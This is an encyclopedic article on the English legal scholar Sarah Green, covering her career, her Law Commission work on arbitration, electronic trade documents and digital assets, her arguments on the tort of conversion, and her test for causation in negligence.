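# Sarah Green: tort and commercial law scholar and former Law Commissioner

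## Sarah Green's career and present posts

Sarah Green is an English legal scholar who works on tort and commercial law, and especially on how private law deals with digital technology. She is a professor at the University of Bristol Law School, a consultant to the law firm CMS in London, and an arbitrator and mediator in technology disputes. From January 2020 to September 2024 she was Law Commissioner for Commercial and Common Law at the Law Commission, the independent statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms. Her team did the preparatory work for statutes on electronic trade documents, arbitration, and digital assets such as crypto-tokens.

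Private law governs what people and companies owe one another, as distinct from criminal law and the law that controls the state. It includes contract, property and tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue. Negligence is the tort of causing damage by breaching a duty to take reasonable care. Suppose a mechanic changes a wheel and forgets to tighten the nuts, the wheel comes off, and the driver breaks a leg. The driver must prove that the mechanic owed her a duty of care, that he breached it by working less carefully than a reasonable mechanic would, that the breach caused the accident, and that she suffered damage of a kind the law compensates. Causation can be hard to prove, since the wheel might have come off anyway. Green has written at length on that problem, and also on conversion, the tort of dealing with another person's goods in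 a way that denies that person's right to possess them.

### From software to a chair in law

Green studied Jurisprudence, Oxford's law degree, at Balliol College and graduated in 1998. In 1999 she took a master's degree in industrial relations at Oxford's Saïd Business School. Both dates come from the University of Bristol's *Professor Sarah Green appointed as new Law Commissioner* (2019).

She then went into IT at the consulting firm Accenture, which recruited her after a pitch at a graduate careers fair. It sent her on a three-week coding course in Chicago and then had her build websites for Sony's PlayStation 2. She must have stayed only briefly, because her first academic post began in 2001. In March 2020 she described the job to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, as "essentially a coder". By then she considered her coding long out of date, though she thought it had left her with a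 grasp of how programs are put together. The government mentioned her understanding of software when it made her a Law Commissioner.

Sources agree on the outline of Green's academic career but not on her titles. The government's notice of August 2019, *Two Law Commissioners appointed to the Law Commission*, lists her as a lecturer at Birmingham from 2001 to 2010, then as Professor of the Law of Obligations at Oxford, and at Bristol from 2017. ("Obligations" is the legal term for contract, tort and a few smaller subjects.) CMS's current profile lists her as a professor at all three universities. This is probably a mistake for Birmingham, since the government, Bristol and the Law Commission all call her a lecturer there. She did become a professor at Oxford, but it is unclear when. The University of Oxford's *Annual Halsbury Society Lecture 2023* (2023) describes her as a professor there from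 September 2010 to August 2017, while the official notices give the title without a starting date. She may well have held a more junior post first.

At Bristol she became Professor of Private Law. By 2019 she was also Articles Editor of the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies* and a member of the editorial team of the *Professional Negligence Law Reports*. By then she had published on virtual currencies, the sale of digitised goods and wage theft. She has kept up the interest in employment that her master's degree suggests. Her recent publications, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Sarah Green*, include an article on "fire and rehire", the practice of dismissing staff and taking them back on worse terms, and work on smart contracts and the conversion of digital assets.

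### What a Law Commissioner does

Parliament created the Law Commission through the Law Commissions Act 1965. Five Commissioners head it. The Chair is a Court of Appeal judge, and each of the other four leads a team of lawyers and researchers in one field: criminal law; property, family and trust law; public law and the law in Wales; or commercial and common law. Green led the commercial and common law team. The Lord Chancellor, the minister in charge of the justice system, appoints all five Commissioners. The Ministry of Justice sponsors the Commission but does not direct its conclusions. According to the Law Commission's *About us*, the Commission can depart from government policy, and ministers can ignore its recommendations.

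Many projects begin with a request from a government department. The team studies the existing law, publishes a consultation paper with provisional proposals, considers the responses and decides its policy. It then reports, sometimes with a draft Bill prepared by parliamentary drafters on secondment to the Commission. Green told Counsel that all the Commissioners also meet with the Chair to review one another's work. A Commission report is therefore a collective product, even when one Commissioner's team wrote nearly all of it.

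The report does not itself change the law. Ministers must accept the recommendations and find parliamentary time for a Bill, which both Houses must pass. The Bill becomes an Act on Royal Assent, but it may have no effect until the government brings it into force. Recommendations can stall at any of these points, and some do so for years. An Act of 2009 requires the Lord Chancellor to report to Parliament on how far the government has implemented them.

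### The work she inherited

On 28 August 2019 the government announced Green's appointment as a Law Commissioner for five years from 1 January 2020. The University of Oxford's lecture notice gives 2019 as her first year in office, probably because someone confused the announcement date with the start date. She replaced Stephen Lewis. She and Penney Lewis, the new Commissioner for Criminal Law, were the first appointed through a recruitment process in which the Commission publicised its vacancies to people who might not otherwise have applied and looked for lawyers whose skills matched the problems it expected to face. Bristol gave Green unpaid leave, and she kept her chair.

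She arrived with plans to work on smart contracts and digital assets, but she also inherited three older projects that had little to do with computers. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026) records their very different outcomes.

The "right to manage" lets leaseholders, who own their flats for a fixed number of years, take over the running of their building. On 21 July 2020, less than seven months into Green's term, the Commission published its report on how to make the right easier to use, so most of the work must have been done before she joined. Parliament enacted key recommendations in the Leasehold and Freehold Reform Act 2024. In February 2026 the government was still promising to legislate for the rest.

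The project on consumer prepayments concerned people who pay a retailer in advance, for instance through a deposit or gift voucher, before it becomes insolvent. These customers are unsecured creditors, so they are among the last to be paid and often get nothing. The Commission had reported on this in 2016, and the remaining question was when a consumer becomes the owner of goods that the retailer has not yet delivered. A customer who already owns a sofa in the warehouse can claim it, instead of having only a claim for money against an insolvent company. At the government's request, the Commission published a further report with a draft Bill in April 2021, during Green's tenure. The government then decided against changing the rules because it concluded that online retailers would have to alter their order processing radically to make the new ones work. A separate recommendation from 2016,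 to protect money that consumers pay into Christmas savings clubs and similar schemes, became law and took effect on 1 January 2026.

Intermediated securities are shares and bonds that an investor holds through a chain of banks and brokers. Few investors now receive a paper certificate. An electronic register called CREST records the holdings, and the name on the company's own register of members is usually an intermediary's. This makes trading fast and cheap, but the person whose money is at stake is not legally a member of the company. She may be unable to vote, and it is uncertain what remedy she has if an intermediary in the chain gets into financial difficulty. The Commission published a study of the problem in November 2020. It set out several possible responses:

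- a duty on intermediaries to arrange for investors to vote and attend meetings if they ask to;
- a way for investors to hold shares directly in electronic form;
- a rule for sharing out an insolvent intermediary's assets in proportion among the investors.

This was a scoping study, which analysed the law and described options without recommending any of them. The Law Commission's *Professor Penney Lewis reappointed as Commissioner*, which also announced Green's departure, therefore overstates the work when it lists intermediated securities among the subjects on which she produced recommendations. A government-commissioned review of how companies raise capital drew on the study in 2022. A Digitisation Taskforce followed, and in July 2025 it made 16 recommendations, several of which take up options from the Commission's list. The government has accepted them.

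### The Arbitration Act 2025

The Law Commission's *Review of the Arbitration Act 1996* names Green as the Commissioner for the project. The Ministry of Justice asked the Commission in March 2021 whether the Act, which governed arbitration, needed amending. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute appoint a private decision-maker instead of going to court. It is a large business in London, and the government counts at least 5,000 arbitrations a year in England and Wales, worth £2.5 billion in fees.

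Her team published consultation papers in September 2022 and March 2023 and a final report, with a draft Bill, in September 2023. Consultees had repeatedly told the Commission that the 1996 Act worked well and that they did not want wholesale reform, so it recommended only a few larger changes and some minor corrections. The larger changes included a statutory duty on arbitrators to disclose anything that might cast reasonable doubt on their impartiality, and a power to dispose quickly of claims or defences with no real prospect of success. The Commission also recommended a clear rule on which country's law governs an arbitration agreement, and wider protection for arbitrators who resign or whom a party tries to remove. Another recommendation concerned section 67, which allows a party to challenge an award in court on the ground that the arbitrators had no jurisdiction. The last was to clarify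 the courts' powers to support arbitrations, including those before an emergency arbitrator.

The matter then passed to ministers and Parliament. The Conservative government introduced a Bill on 21 November 2023, which fell when the 2024 general election was called. The new Labour government introduced its own on 18 July 2024. According to Legal Futures' *Keeping us ahead of the world*, it passed easily, and the only dispute was over whether it should also deal with corruption in arbitration. It received Royal Assent on 24 February 2025 and came into force on 1 August 2025, for arbitrations begun on or after that day in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

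The government said that it had accepted the Commission's recommendations in full, but Arbitration Law Monthly's *Reform of arbitration law* (2025) finds "some limited modifications" in the Act. The Commission still had unusual success, helped by modest proposals and support from both main parties. CMS describes Green as responsible for the Act, which is fair shorthand for leading the review. She was still in office when each government introduced its Bill, but had left five months before the Act received Royal Assent.

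### Departure and succession

Green's term was due to run until the end of December 2024, but she stepped down in September. She had told the Law Commission before the round of reappointments that she would leave. The Commission gave no reason when it announced her departure. In her statement, she said she was proudest of the work on electronic trade documents, digital assets and arbitration.

Nobody succeeded her for a year. David Hertzell provided what the Law Commission called interim support and leadership for the commercial and common law team until Solène Rowan, a professor of contract law at King's College London, became Commissioner on 8 September 2025. Rowan's term runs to September 2030.

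### Her posts in late 2026

Green is back at Bristol, which now gives her title as "Professor in Law"; other biographies still use the older title, Professor of Private Law. According to CMS (2026), she joined the firm in May 2026. She is a consultant in its crypto and digital assets team. Much of her work there concerns tokenisation (representing an asset, such as a share in an investment fund, by a token on a digital ledger) and the replacement of paper documents in trade finance.

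She also sits as an independent arbitrator and mediator at Newmans Row in London. SCL's *Sarah Green* lists her speciality there as crypto and blockchain disputes, while Chambers and Partners' *About Sarah Green* gives the broader category of digital and technology disputes.

Her other continuing role is on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales. LawtechUK, the government-funded programme whose panel set up the taskforce, still listed her as a member in September 2026, but under her old Law Commission title. CMS and Chambers and Partners both confirm her membership, and she was one of the experts consulted for the taskforce's 2026 statement on AI liability. Vos also chairs an International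 Jurisdiction Taskforce, which looks for ways to reduce legal barriers to digital assets across borders, and Green is one of its four other British members.

It is less clear whether she still works for D2 Legal Technology, a legal data consultancy. After leaving the Law Commission, she joined the company as head of its digital assets and electronic trade documents practice, according to Solicitors Journal's *Professor Sarah Green joins D2LT*. PRIME Finance's *Professor Sarah Green*, an undated biography still online in July 2026, described her as a head of practice there. But SCL's biography, which is recent enough to mention the digital assets statute of December 2025, calls her only a consultant to the company, and neither CMS nor Chambers and Partners mentions it. She most likely gave up the leadership role before or around the time she joined CMS, but may still be a consultant to D2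 Legal Technology.

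## Conversion and property in digital assets

Green's work on digital property grew out of her work on conversion, a tort that the courts developed for physical goods. *The Tort of Conversion* (2009), which she wrote with the barrister John Randall QC, was the first modern English treatise on the subject. It sets out three elements of the tort. The claimant must have a better right than the defendant to possess the goods, the claimant must lose the full benefit of that right, and the defendant must have assumed the right for himself.

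According to Liu (2025), in *Interference Torts in the Digital Asset World*, a claimant in conversion need not own the goods but must have possessed them, or had a right to immediate possession, at the time. If a stranger takes a van during a year-long hire, therefore, the hirer can sue in conversion but the owner cannot. The defendant's act must have been deliberate and must have excluded the claimant from the goods. Taking, selling or destroying goods usually counts, as does keeping them with the intention of asserting ownership. But when an official served an invalid notice ordering a ship to stay in port, the court found no conversion, because nobody had touched or restrained the ship and the owner still possessed it.

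Conversion requires a deliberate act, but liability is strict, so honesty and care are no defence. Lord Hoffmann gave an example from the 1870s in the House of Lords' *OBG Ltd and others v. Allan and others* (2007), in which buyers of cotton were liable to its true owner even though they had dealt in good faith through a Liverpool broker. One judge defended this as a rule that protects property, under which people deal with goods "at their peril". Another thought it hard on innocent buyers but left any change to Parliament, which has since protected particular groups, such as banks that collect cheques for customers who have no right to them.

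The usual remedy for conversion is damages equal to the value of the goods, plus compensation for further losses. Under the Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977, a court can instead order the defendant to return the goods, or let him choose between returning them and paying damages.

Suppose a thief takes Anna's bicycle from her shed and sells it to Ben, who pays a fair price and has no reason to be suspicious. Ben has converted the bicycle. He is not guilty of theft, because he was not dishonest, and he was not negligent, because a careful buyer would have done the same. He has not committed trespass to goods either, because that requires direct physical interference with goods in someone else's possession, and Anna no longer possessed the bicycle when he first touched it. If the thief had only scratched the frame and left the bicycle in the shed, Anna's claim would have been for trespass.

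### The argument over OBG v Allan

Green and Randall thought that conversion had stagnated. They blamed its tangled history and the lack of any systematic study of it in England, since property lawyers and tort lawyers each regarded it as the other's business. They thought it was well suited to modern commerce if the courts would develop it. Lord Neuberger (2009) wrote in the book's foreword that they argued this "with considerable force".

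The book originated in OBG v Allan, in which Randall was lead counsel for the losing company. He says in the preface that the case brought him into contact with Green. OBG was a civil engineering company in financial trouble. In June 1992 a creditor appointed receivers to take control of its assets, under a charge that turned out to be invalid. Acting in good faith, the receivers took over the premises and equipment and negotiated over OBG's contracts. They agreed in principle to accept £400,000 for a claim against its main customer. The trial judge put OBG's loss at £1,854,000, most of which was the difference between the £400,000 and what he thought the claim had been worth on the day the receivers were appointed. The receivers admitted converting the equipment, but denied that anyone could convert a contractual claim.

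The Law Lords agreed with them by three to two and confined conversion to tangible things. A contractual claim is a "thing in action", an intangible right that its holder can enforce only by suing. Lord Hoffmann relied partly on the history of conversion, which descends from an action in which the claimant alleged, fictitiously, that he had lost his goods and the defendant had found them. The 1977 Act's definition of goods also excludes things in action. English law is wary of making people pay for purely financial loss, and he thought it "an extraordinary step" to impose strict liability for such loss on receivers who had acted honestly. Lord Walker considered extending conversion too far-reaching a change for judges and wanted Parliament to make it, after the Law Commission had looked at it.

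Lord Nicholls, dissenting, pointed out that a person who misappropriates a cheque is liable in conversion for the sum written on it, although the cheque is only a slip of paper. He argued that the courts were in substance already protecting the contractual right behind the paper, and had no principled reason to protect some contractual rights in this way and not others. He left open whether the same should apply to intellectual property and other intangibles. Baroness Hale went further, saying that once the law recognises something as property, it should give the owner a proprietary remedy against anyone who usurps it. Lord Hoffmann replied that judges had invented the cheque rule to fill a particular gap, and that it could not support a general system of strict liability. Gregory Mitchell, in *Economic tort (2)*, called the minority view "powerful", although he had been the receivers' counsel.

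Green (2008), in *To have and to hold?*, sided with the minority and described the majority's approach as "outdated". She pointed out that companies' intangible assets are routinely worth far more than their physical ones, and that the receivers had taken control of nearly 90% of what OBG owned by dealing with its contracts. The torts that protect business interests did not apply, because the receivers had used no unlawful means and had caused no breach of contract. Green wrote that their actions "were not bad, but they were wrongful", and she thought conversion was the tort that allowed courts to draw that distinction. She argued for extending conversion because it imposes strict liability, which was Lord Hoffmann's reason for wanting to keep it narrow.

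The facts of the case somewhat support his view. Strict liability would have made the receivers pay even though OBG was heading for liquidation anyway, its liquidator joined in the final settlement, and nobody showed that the receivers had caused the shortfall.

### Which intangible things can a person possess?

Green argued that people could possess some intangible things. The book sets two main tests. The thing must be excludable, meaning that one person can have exclusive control of it, and exhaustible, meaning roughly that a person can lose it or have it stolen. Green and Randall apply these tests to software, to intangible property such as contractual rights, and to information. Liu notes that they argued that conversion should cover "digitised products" such as software.

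In 2019 Green and Ferdisha Snagg developed the idea in a chapter on securities and distributed ledgers, which are shared databases such as blockchains. According to Liu's summary, they argued that an abstract thing, such as a debt, exists only through the legal system and the relationships between people, while a concrete thing exists whether or not anyone claims rights in it. They classed crypto-securities as concrete, like tables and chairs, because a holder can exclude everyone else from them and can also lose them. They regarded tangibility as only a rough sign that a thing was concrete, and thought the law had put too much weight on it.

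This is narrower than what Green wanted in 2008, when she criticised the Law Lords for leaving a company's debts and contracts outside conversion. The 2019 distinction treats debts as abstract. It is also easier to reconcile with OBG, which was about contractual rights.

Reviewers mostly admired the book, but they also raised doubts about strict liability. Morgan (2010), in *The Tort of Conversion, by Sarah Green and John Randall QC*, contrasted the book's account of who may sue with a warning from the scholar N. Curwen. A person who induces someone to break a contract is liable only if he intended the breach. Curwen feared that letting too many people sue in conversion would replace that requirement with strict liability in commercial dealings where third parties' interests in goods are extremely hard to discover.

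Liu extends the worry to digital assets. Anyone who sees a parked car knows that it probably belongs to someone and so has fair warning not to interfere with it, but a crypto-token has no visible boundary to give that warning. In one of Liu's examples, a website publishes the wrong score for a match, and a program that relies on the site to settle bets pays tokens to the wrong person. Under a strict rule, the website's operator might have to pay for the lost tokens even if he did not know that the program existed. In Liu's other example, a developer uses a built-in "kill switch" to freeze tokens during a hack. That would resemble conversion, and the existing defences would often fail.

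These are good reasons not to extend the whole tort unchanged to digital assets. They have less force in the ordinary case, where a thief knowingly moves someone else's bitcoin. Lai argues in *Conversion of cryptoassets* that it is arbitrary to deny the owner a claim in conversion merely because bitcoin is intangible.

### The two statutes

Green became a Law Commissioner in 2020, which allowed her to carry out the review that Lord Walker had called for. Her team's two projects on digital property took different approaches.

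The project on trade documents extended possession itself to some electronic documents. The holder of a bill of lading, which a shipping company issues for cargo, can claim the goods at the port, so traders can sell a cargo while it is still at sea by handing over the paper. An electronic version could not be used this way because the law did not recognise possession of a computer file. The Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 allows people to possess electronic trade documents that meet certain conditions. Broadly, a reliable system must ensure that only one person, or one group acting together, can control the document at a time, and that a transfer ends the previous holder's control. The conditions resemble Green's tests of excludability and exhaustibility, but they apply only to trade documents. Liu stresses that Parliament wanted only to give electronic documents the same treatment as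 the paper ones they replace.

The Law Commission estimates that trade could grow by $10 trillion across the G7 and the Commonwealth, and that the Act enables traders to handle 80–90% of international trade transactions digitally. Growth on that scale would also require other countries to change their laws and traders to give up paper.

The digital assets project did not change the law of possession. English law traditionally divides personal property, which is broadly everything except land, into things in possession, such as bicycles, and things in action, such as debts. In 1885 a judge declared that there was no category in between. Bitcoin fits neither category well, because nobody can touch it and it is not a claim against anyone. Whether it counts as property matters because, as the Law Commission (2024) explained, property rights are in principle enforceable against anyone, while a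 contractual right is enforceable only against someone who has taken on a duty.

In June 2023 the Commission recommended legislation to confirm a third category of personal property. It set no clear boundaries for the category and left the courts to decide what belongs in it, according to the Law Commission's *New recommendations for reform and development of the law on digital assets*. It published a draft Bill in July 2024. The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which is closely based on that draft, received Royal Assent on 2 December 2025. Under its one substantive section, a thing "is not prevented from being the object of personal property rights" just because it fits neither of the two traditional categories. The section expressly includes digital and electronic things.

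The Act's double negative removes one objection to treating crypto-tokens as property and leaves the rest to judges. Parliament did not declare that the tokens are property or list what qualifies. In the University of Bristol's *Law School Academic Plays Key Role in Landmark Digital Assets Legislation*, Green says the Act is very concise but "the change it facilitates" is substantial. That is a little generous, because the Commission had itself found that the courts had been moving towards a third category for ten years, and the Act mainly makes their position secure.

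Sheehan (2026), a professor at Leeds, doubts in *Theft and 'Quasi-Conversion' of Crypto-Assets* that the law needed a third category. Sheehan would treat any property that nobody can physically possess as a thing in action. The Commission had argued in part that thieves can steal crypto-tokens but not things in action. Sheehan replies that people do in effect steal shares, which are things in action. In a 2024 case, a woman transferred her former mother-in-law's shares to herself, signing as "J Keegan", and then wound up the company. The Court of Appeal refused to disregard the share register, which showed her as the owner.

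### A stolen bill of lading and a stolen bitcoin

Suppose a hacker breaks into a coffee importer's computers. He transfers an electronic bill of lading for a container of coffee to himself, then takes the company's bitcoin.

The importer should be able to sue in conversion for the bill of lading. It possessed the document, which the 2023 Act makes possible, and the hacker deliberately took it. Liu also concludes that a person can convert an electronic trade document. By analogy with the cheque cases, damages would probably reflect the value of the coffee. The hacker might object that OBG confined the tort to tangible things, but Parliament has since allowed possession of this kind of intangible.

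In its 2022 consultation paper, the Law Commission saw good arguments for extending conversion to digital assets by statute, with a defence for people who buy them honestly. It had dropped the idea by its final report in 2023, because it thought digital assets behave too differently from goods and saw problems with strict liability. It concluded that the existing tort of conversion does not cover crypto-tokens, but that the courts could develop a separate tort by analogy.

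The Commission thought the resulting gap was small. If a thief keeps the bitcoin, the owner can usually recover it or sue for unjust enrichment, a claim that reverses a gain made at someone else's expense. But a wrongdoer who "burns" a token, by sending it to an address from which nobody can retrieve it, gains nothing. Harbottle & Lewis' *Digital assets* also explains that unjust enrichment is poorly suited to a wrong that consists of interfering with property.

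This differs considerably from the argument Green made with Snagg four years earlier. Because a Commission report is a collective product, this one does not show whether she had changed her mind or accepted a compromise. She has since returned to the subject in "Conversion of Digital Assets", an article in Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly.

The High Court in England considered whether a claim in conversion can cover bitcoin in *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li & Anor* (2026). A man alleged that his estranged wife had secretly recorded him to learn the 24 words that gave access to his bitcoin, and had then moved 2,323 bitcoin, worth between £160 million and £180 million. He sued in conversion, among other torts. His counsel argued that the Law Lords in *OBG* had never considered a third category of property. He also cited foreign cases, including a 2019 New Zealand decision that digital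 files can be the subject of a conversion claim because they meet the two tests Green and Randall had used.

Mr Justice Cotter struck out the conversion claim on 10 March 2026. He had to follow OBG, and he observed that the Commission had examined the whole subject without recommending extending conversion. DLA Piper's *Conversion and cryptoassets* (2026) describes this as the first English judgment to test the point.

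The husband could still win on other grounds. The judge had allowed him to add claims for unjust enrichment and for a constructive trust, under which a court treats the person holding an asset as a trustee for its true owner. The judge thought it would be contrary to common ideas of property if the husband proved the theft and got nothing back. He also left open the possibility of the new tort that the Commission had suggested, although he could not yet see the need for it.

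If the courts create such a tort, they will have to decide what a defendant must have known to be liable. Sheehan would require some knowledge that he was interfering with another person's asset, which would meet much of the objection to strict liability. Australian courts may take a course closer to Green's academic work. *Conversion of Bitcoin* (Foster, 2025) reports that in Poulton v Conrad, a Tasmanian appeal of September 2025, one judge concluded that a person can convert bitcoin, while the other two said that the parties had not fully argued the point at trial. The further appeal raises the question directly, and the High Court of Australia's *Short Particulars of Cases* (2026) lists the hearing for 13 August 2026.

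## Her test for causation in negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach caused her damage. Green wrote *Causation in Negligence* (2015) as a guide through a "maze" of case law in which lawyers struggled even to identify which legal test applied. She proposed a single procedure for all the cases, which she called the Necessary Breach Analysis.

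### The but-for test and the two hunters

The usual test of factual causation is whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's breach. As Robertson (2009) explains, the claimant identifies an injury and the conduct she blames for it, and the court decides whether that conduct was necessary for the injury. In the case of the mechanic who forgot to tighten the wheel nuts, the court imagines the same journey with the nuts tight. His carelessness caused the driver's broken leg if it is more than 50% likely that the wheel would have stayed on, but not if the axle was about to snap anyway. Hughes-Davies and Tamblyn, in *Negligence causation*, point out that the court is deciding what would have happened in a course of events that never took place, so its answer is not a historical fact.

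The but-for test works for most accidents, but it fails when two causes coincide and either alone would have been enough. Suppose two hunters carelessly fire at the same moment, both bullets hit a walker, and either wound would have killed her. She would have died even if only one of them had fired, so under the test neither hunter caused her death.

Lawyers call this overdetermination. English courts do not let such defendants escape liability. S. H. Bailey (2018), in *'Material contribution' after Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board*, cites a 2014 High Court decision as recognising an exception for cases with several wrongful causes, each sufficient by itself. But every such exception makes the law more complicated, and Green wanted a test that reached the right answer without one.

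### The two stages

Green kept the but-for question but asked it about all the breaches at once. Samuel Chan (2015), in his review *Causation in Negligence by Sarah Green*, sets out her two stages:

- **Stage 1:** taking all the breaches of duty together, the court decides whether, more likely than not, a breach changed the normal course of events so that damage occurred which would not otherwise have occurred when it did. The damage may be only part of a larger injury.
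- **Stage 2:** the court takes each defendant separately and decides whether the effect of that defendant's breach was operative when the damage occurred.

Three principles support the test. A defendant is liable only if he made a difference to what happened to the claimant, and only for that difference. He must also take his victim as he finds her. If a careless driver gently knocks a woman with brittle bones and her hip breaks, he must pay for the broken hip, even though most people would only have been bruised.

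A breach is "operative" if no later event has ended its effect and the damage is of a reasonably foreseeable type. As Chan notes, these conditions closely resemble the existing doctrines on intervening acts and remoteness of damage. Courts usually apply those doctrines as a separate step, after deciding whether the breach in fact caused the damage. Green merged the two steps because she saw no point in tracing a cause that would turn out to be legally irrelevant, and she thought that separating them underestimated the judges.

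In the hunters' case, the court first asks what would have happened if neither hunter had fired. The walker would have survived, so the claim passes Stage 1. The court then considers each bullet separately. Nothing interrupted the effect of either one, both wounds were lethal at the same instant, and death is a foreseeable result of careless shooting. Both breaches were therefore operative, and both hunters are liable.

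Stage 2 matters more in Green's example of a careless motorcyclist who kills a pedestrian carrying a cup of coffee that a café has carelessly and lethally contaminated. Without those two breaches she would have lived, so the claim again passes Stage 1. The motorcyclist's breach was operative because the collision killed her, but the café's was not, because she never drank the coffee and the risk it created never materialised. Only the motorcyclist is liable, and he cannot escape liability by arguing that the coffee would have killed her minutes later, because the court has already set both breaches aside at Stage 1.

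The best-known alternative is the American scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. It also treats both hunters as causes of the walker's death, because each bullet, combined with conditions such as her position, was enough to kill her. But NESS is a general account of causation, so the law must then choose among the causes it identifies, whereas Green begins with breaches of duty.

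Her narrower approach has some judicial sympathy. Lord Hoffmann asked in 2011 what entitled academics to tell judges to adopt a philosophically privileged idea of causation with criteria that the law did not require. Academic opinion leans against it. S. H. Bailey calls Green's approach "novel" and lists Sandy Steel and Gemma Turton, who both wrote books on causation at about the same time as her, as supporters of versions of NESS. He adds that a fundamentally different test would need explicit argument in court, which nobody had attempted as of 2018.

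### Innocent causes and the counting rule

In Cook v Lewis, a Canadian case discussed in Gluckstein's *Causation on trial*, two hunters fired but only one shot hit the victim, and he could not prove whose it was. Asbestos cases have the same difficulty, often with more possible defendants and decades of delay. They also involve a further uncertainty. The effect of each bullet was known, but nobody knows whether mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos dust can cause, results from an accumulation of dust or from a single speck.

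In Fairchild, several employers had wrongfully exposed a worker to asbestos. He could not show whose dust had made him ill, so on ordinary principles he would have lost against all of them. The House of Lords made an exception, openly on policy grounds. Green reaches the same result through Stage 1, because if all the dust came from breaches of duty, the worker probably would not have fallen ill without a breach, whichever dust was responsible.

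Stage 2 is harder to satisfy in such a case, because any one employer's dust may have had no effect. Green emphasises that the uncertainty is so deep that people are not even sure what they cannot know. That may be a good reason to relax the rules of proof, but it brings her test close to the exception the House of Lords made.

Many claimants also face an innocent source, in which case Green counts the tortious and innocent sources. If the tortious sources outnumber the innocent ones, she concludes that a breach more likely than not made a difference, but if the numbers are equal, the claim fails. She defends counting as the next best method when the evidence does not allow a court to weigh each source's contribution. It leads her to disagree with the courts in two of the four leading cases.

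| Case | Facts | Breaches against innocent sources | Court's decision | Green's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairchild (2002) | Several employers wrongfully exposed a worker to asbestos, and he developed mesothelioma | All breaches | Liable | Liable |
| Barker v Corus (2006) | Two employers wrongfully exposed a man to asbestos, and he also worked with it while self-employed | 2 to 1 | Liable | Liable |
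| McGhee (1972) | A man who worked in brick kilns developed dermatitis after his employer failed to provide showers | 1 to 1 | Liable | Not liable |
| Sienkiewicz v Greif (2011) | A factory's office worker breathed asbestos at work and in the ordinary outdoor air, and developed mesothelioma | 1 to 1 | Liable | Not liable |

McGhee depended on how long the dust stayed on the man's skin. His employer was at fault only for failing to provide washing facilities, which meant that he went home still covered in dust, and not for the dust that settled on him during the working day. According to Valentine, in *Material contribution*, the medical experts would not say that washing after work would probably have prevented his illness. In Sienkiewicz the factory had increased the woman's exposure by about 18%, so roughly 15% of the asbestos she breathed came from the breach. A court that measured the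 dust and ignored the number of sources would therefore have agreed with Green that the breach was probably not the cause.

In Barker the House of Lords made each employer pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed that for mesothelioma in the Compensation Act 2006, but not for other diseases. When the Court of Appeal extended Fairchild to lung cancer, the Barker rule therefore applied, and the claimant received about a third of full damages (Devereux Chambers, 2016).

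Chan finds the counting rule too mechanical. He imagines a man who has mesothelioma after exposure to asbestos from three tortious sources and two innocent ones. Green's rule makes those responsible for the tortious sources liable. If each source was equally likely to have triggered the disease, the chance that a tortious one did so is 60%. But nobody knows that they were equally likely. If the two innocent sources supplied 80% of the dust, and the chance of triggering the disease rises in proportion to the amount, the figure is only 20%.

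The count also depends on how one divides the sources. A man who spent 20 years among innocent dust and one year with each of two careless employers has two tortious sources and one innocent source, so he wins. If he had spent both years with one careless employer, he would have lost, even though he breathed the same dust.

Chan describes Green as counting in cases of overdetermination too, which raises a further problem. Suppose lightning strikes the walker at the instant the two bullets hit her, and it would also have killed her. The count is two to one against the hunters. Yet if the court removes both shots, as Stage 1 requires, she still dies at the same moment. Counting and the but-for question then lead to opposite results, and it is difficult to see why the court should follow the count.

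Chan would restrict the Necessary Breach Analysis to cases in which every possible cause is a breach. That would remove the guesswork, but Green could no longer explain Barker, where one source was the man's own self-employment. A court could instead infer causation from statistics if the breach more than doubled the claimant's risk, but judges have been wary of that too. In Lord Toulson's judgment in *Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), the Privy Council warned against inferring causation mechanically from increased risk, since "a doubled tiny risk will still be very small". Counting sources is cruder still, because it leaves out the size of the risk.

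### Lost chances and the search for one formula

Some patients can show only that a doctor's mistake reduced their chance of recovery. In Hotson, a boy fell out of a tree, and the hospital took several days to diagnose his hip injury. He was left with a permanent disability, but the fall had probably made it inevitable before he reached the hospital. In Gregg v Scott, a doctor mistook a cancerous lump for a harmless one, and the delay in treatment reduced the patient's chance of long-term survival, which was already below 50%. Both claimants lost in the House of Lords. Green agrees with both results because the breach probably left neither claimant worse off.

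Green distinguishes Chester v Afshar from Hotson and Gregg. A surgeon failed to warn Miss Chester that an operation on her spine carried a small risk of serious nerve damage, and the damage occurred. If warned, Miss Chester would not have had the operation that day, but she could not say that she would never have had it. The House of Lords held the surgeon liable. In Green's view, Miss Chester's chance of avoiding the injury existed independently of the surgeon's breach, which deprived her of it, whereas in Hotson and Gregg the question was whether the patient had ever had a real chance.

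The wording of Stage 1 easily covers Miss Chester's case. With a proper warning she would not have suffered the injury when she did, and because the risk was small on any given day, she would probably have escaped it altogether. Chan thinks this shows that the test is strained, because the surgeon becomes liable for denying his patient a free choice, which is not the same as causing her injury. He would treat Chester as an anomaly that the judges decided on policy grounds. Singapore's High Court has rejected the decision and agreed with Lord Hoffmann's dissent that the issue is whether the patient would have taken the opportunity to avoid or reduce the risk. According to Chan, Green's justification is that English tort law puts correcting wrongs between the parties ahead of distributing losses fairly across society.

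The passage Chan quotes from the book is more guarded than his criticism implies. Green writes that the breach would have had the required effect if, "for instance", Miss Chester had shown that she would never have had the operation. Miss Chester had not shown this. Green may have meant only that a claim of this kind can succeed. If so, Chan's objection applies more to the wording of her test than to her view of the case.

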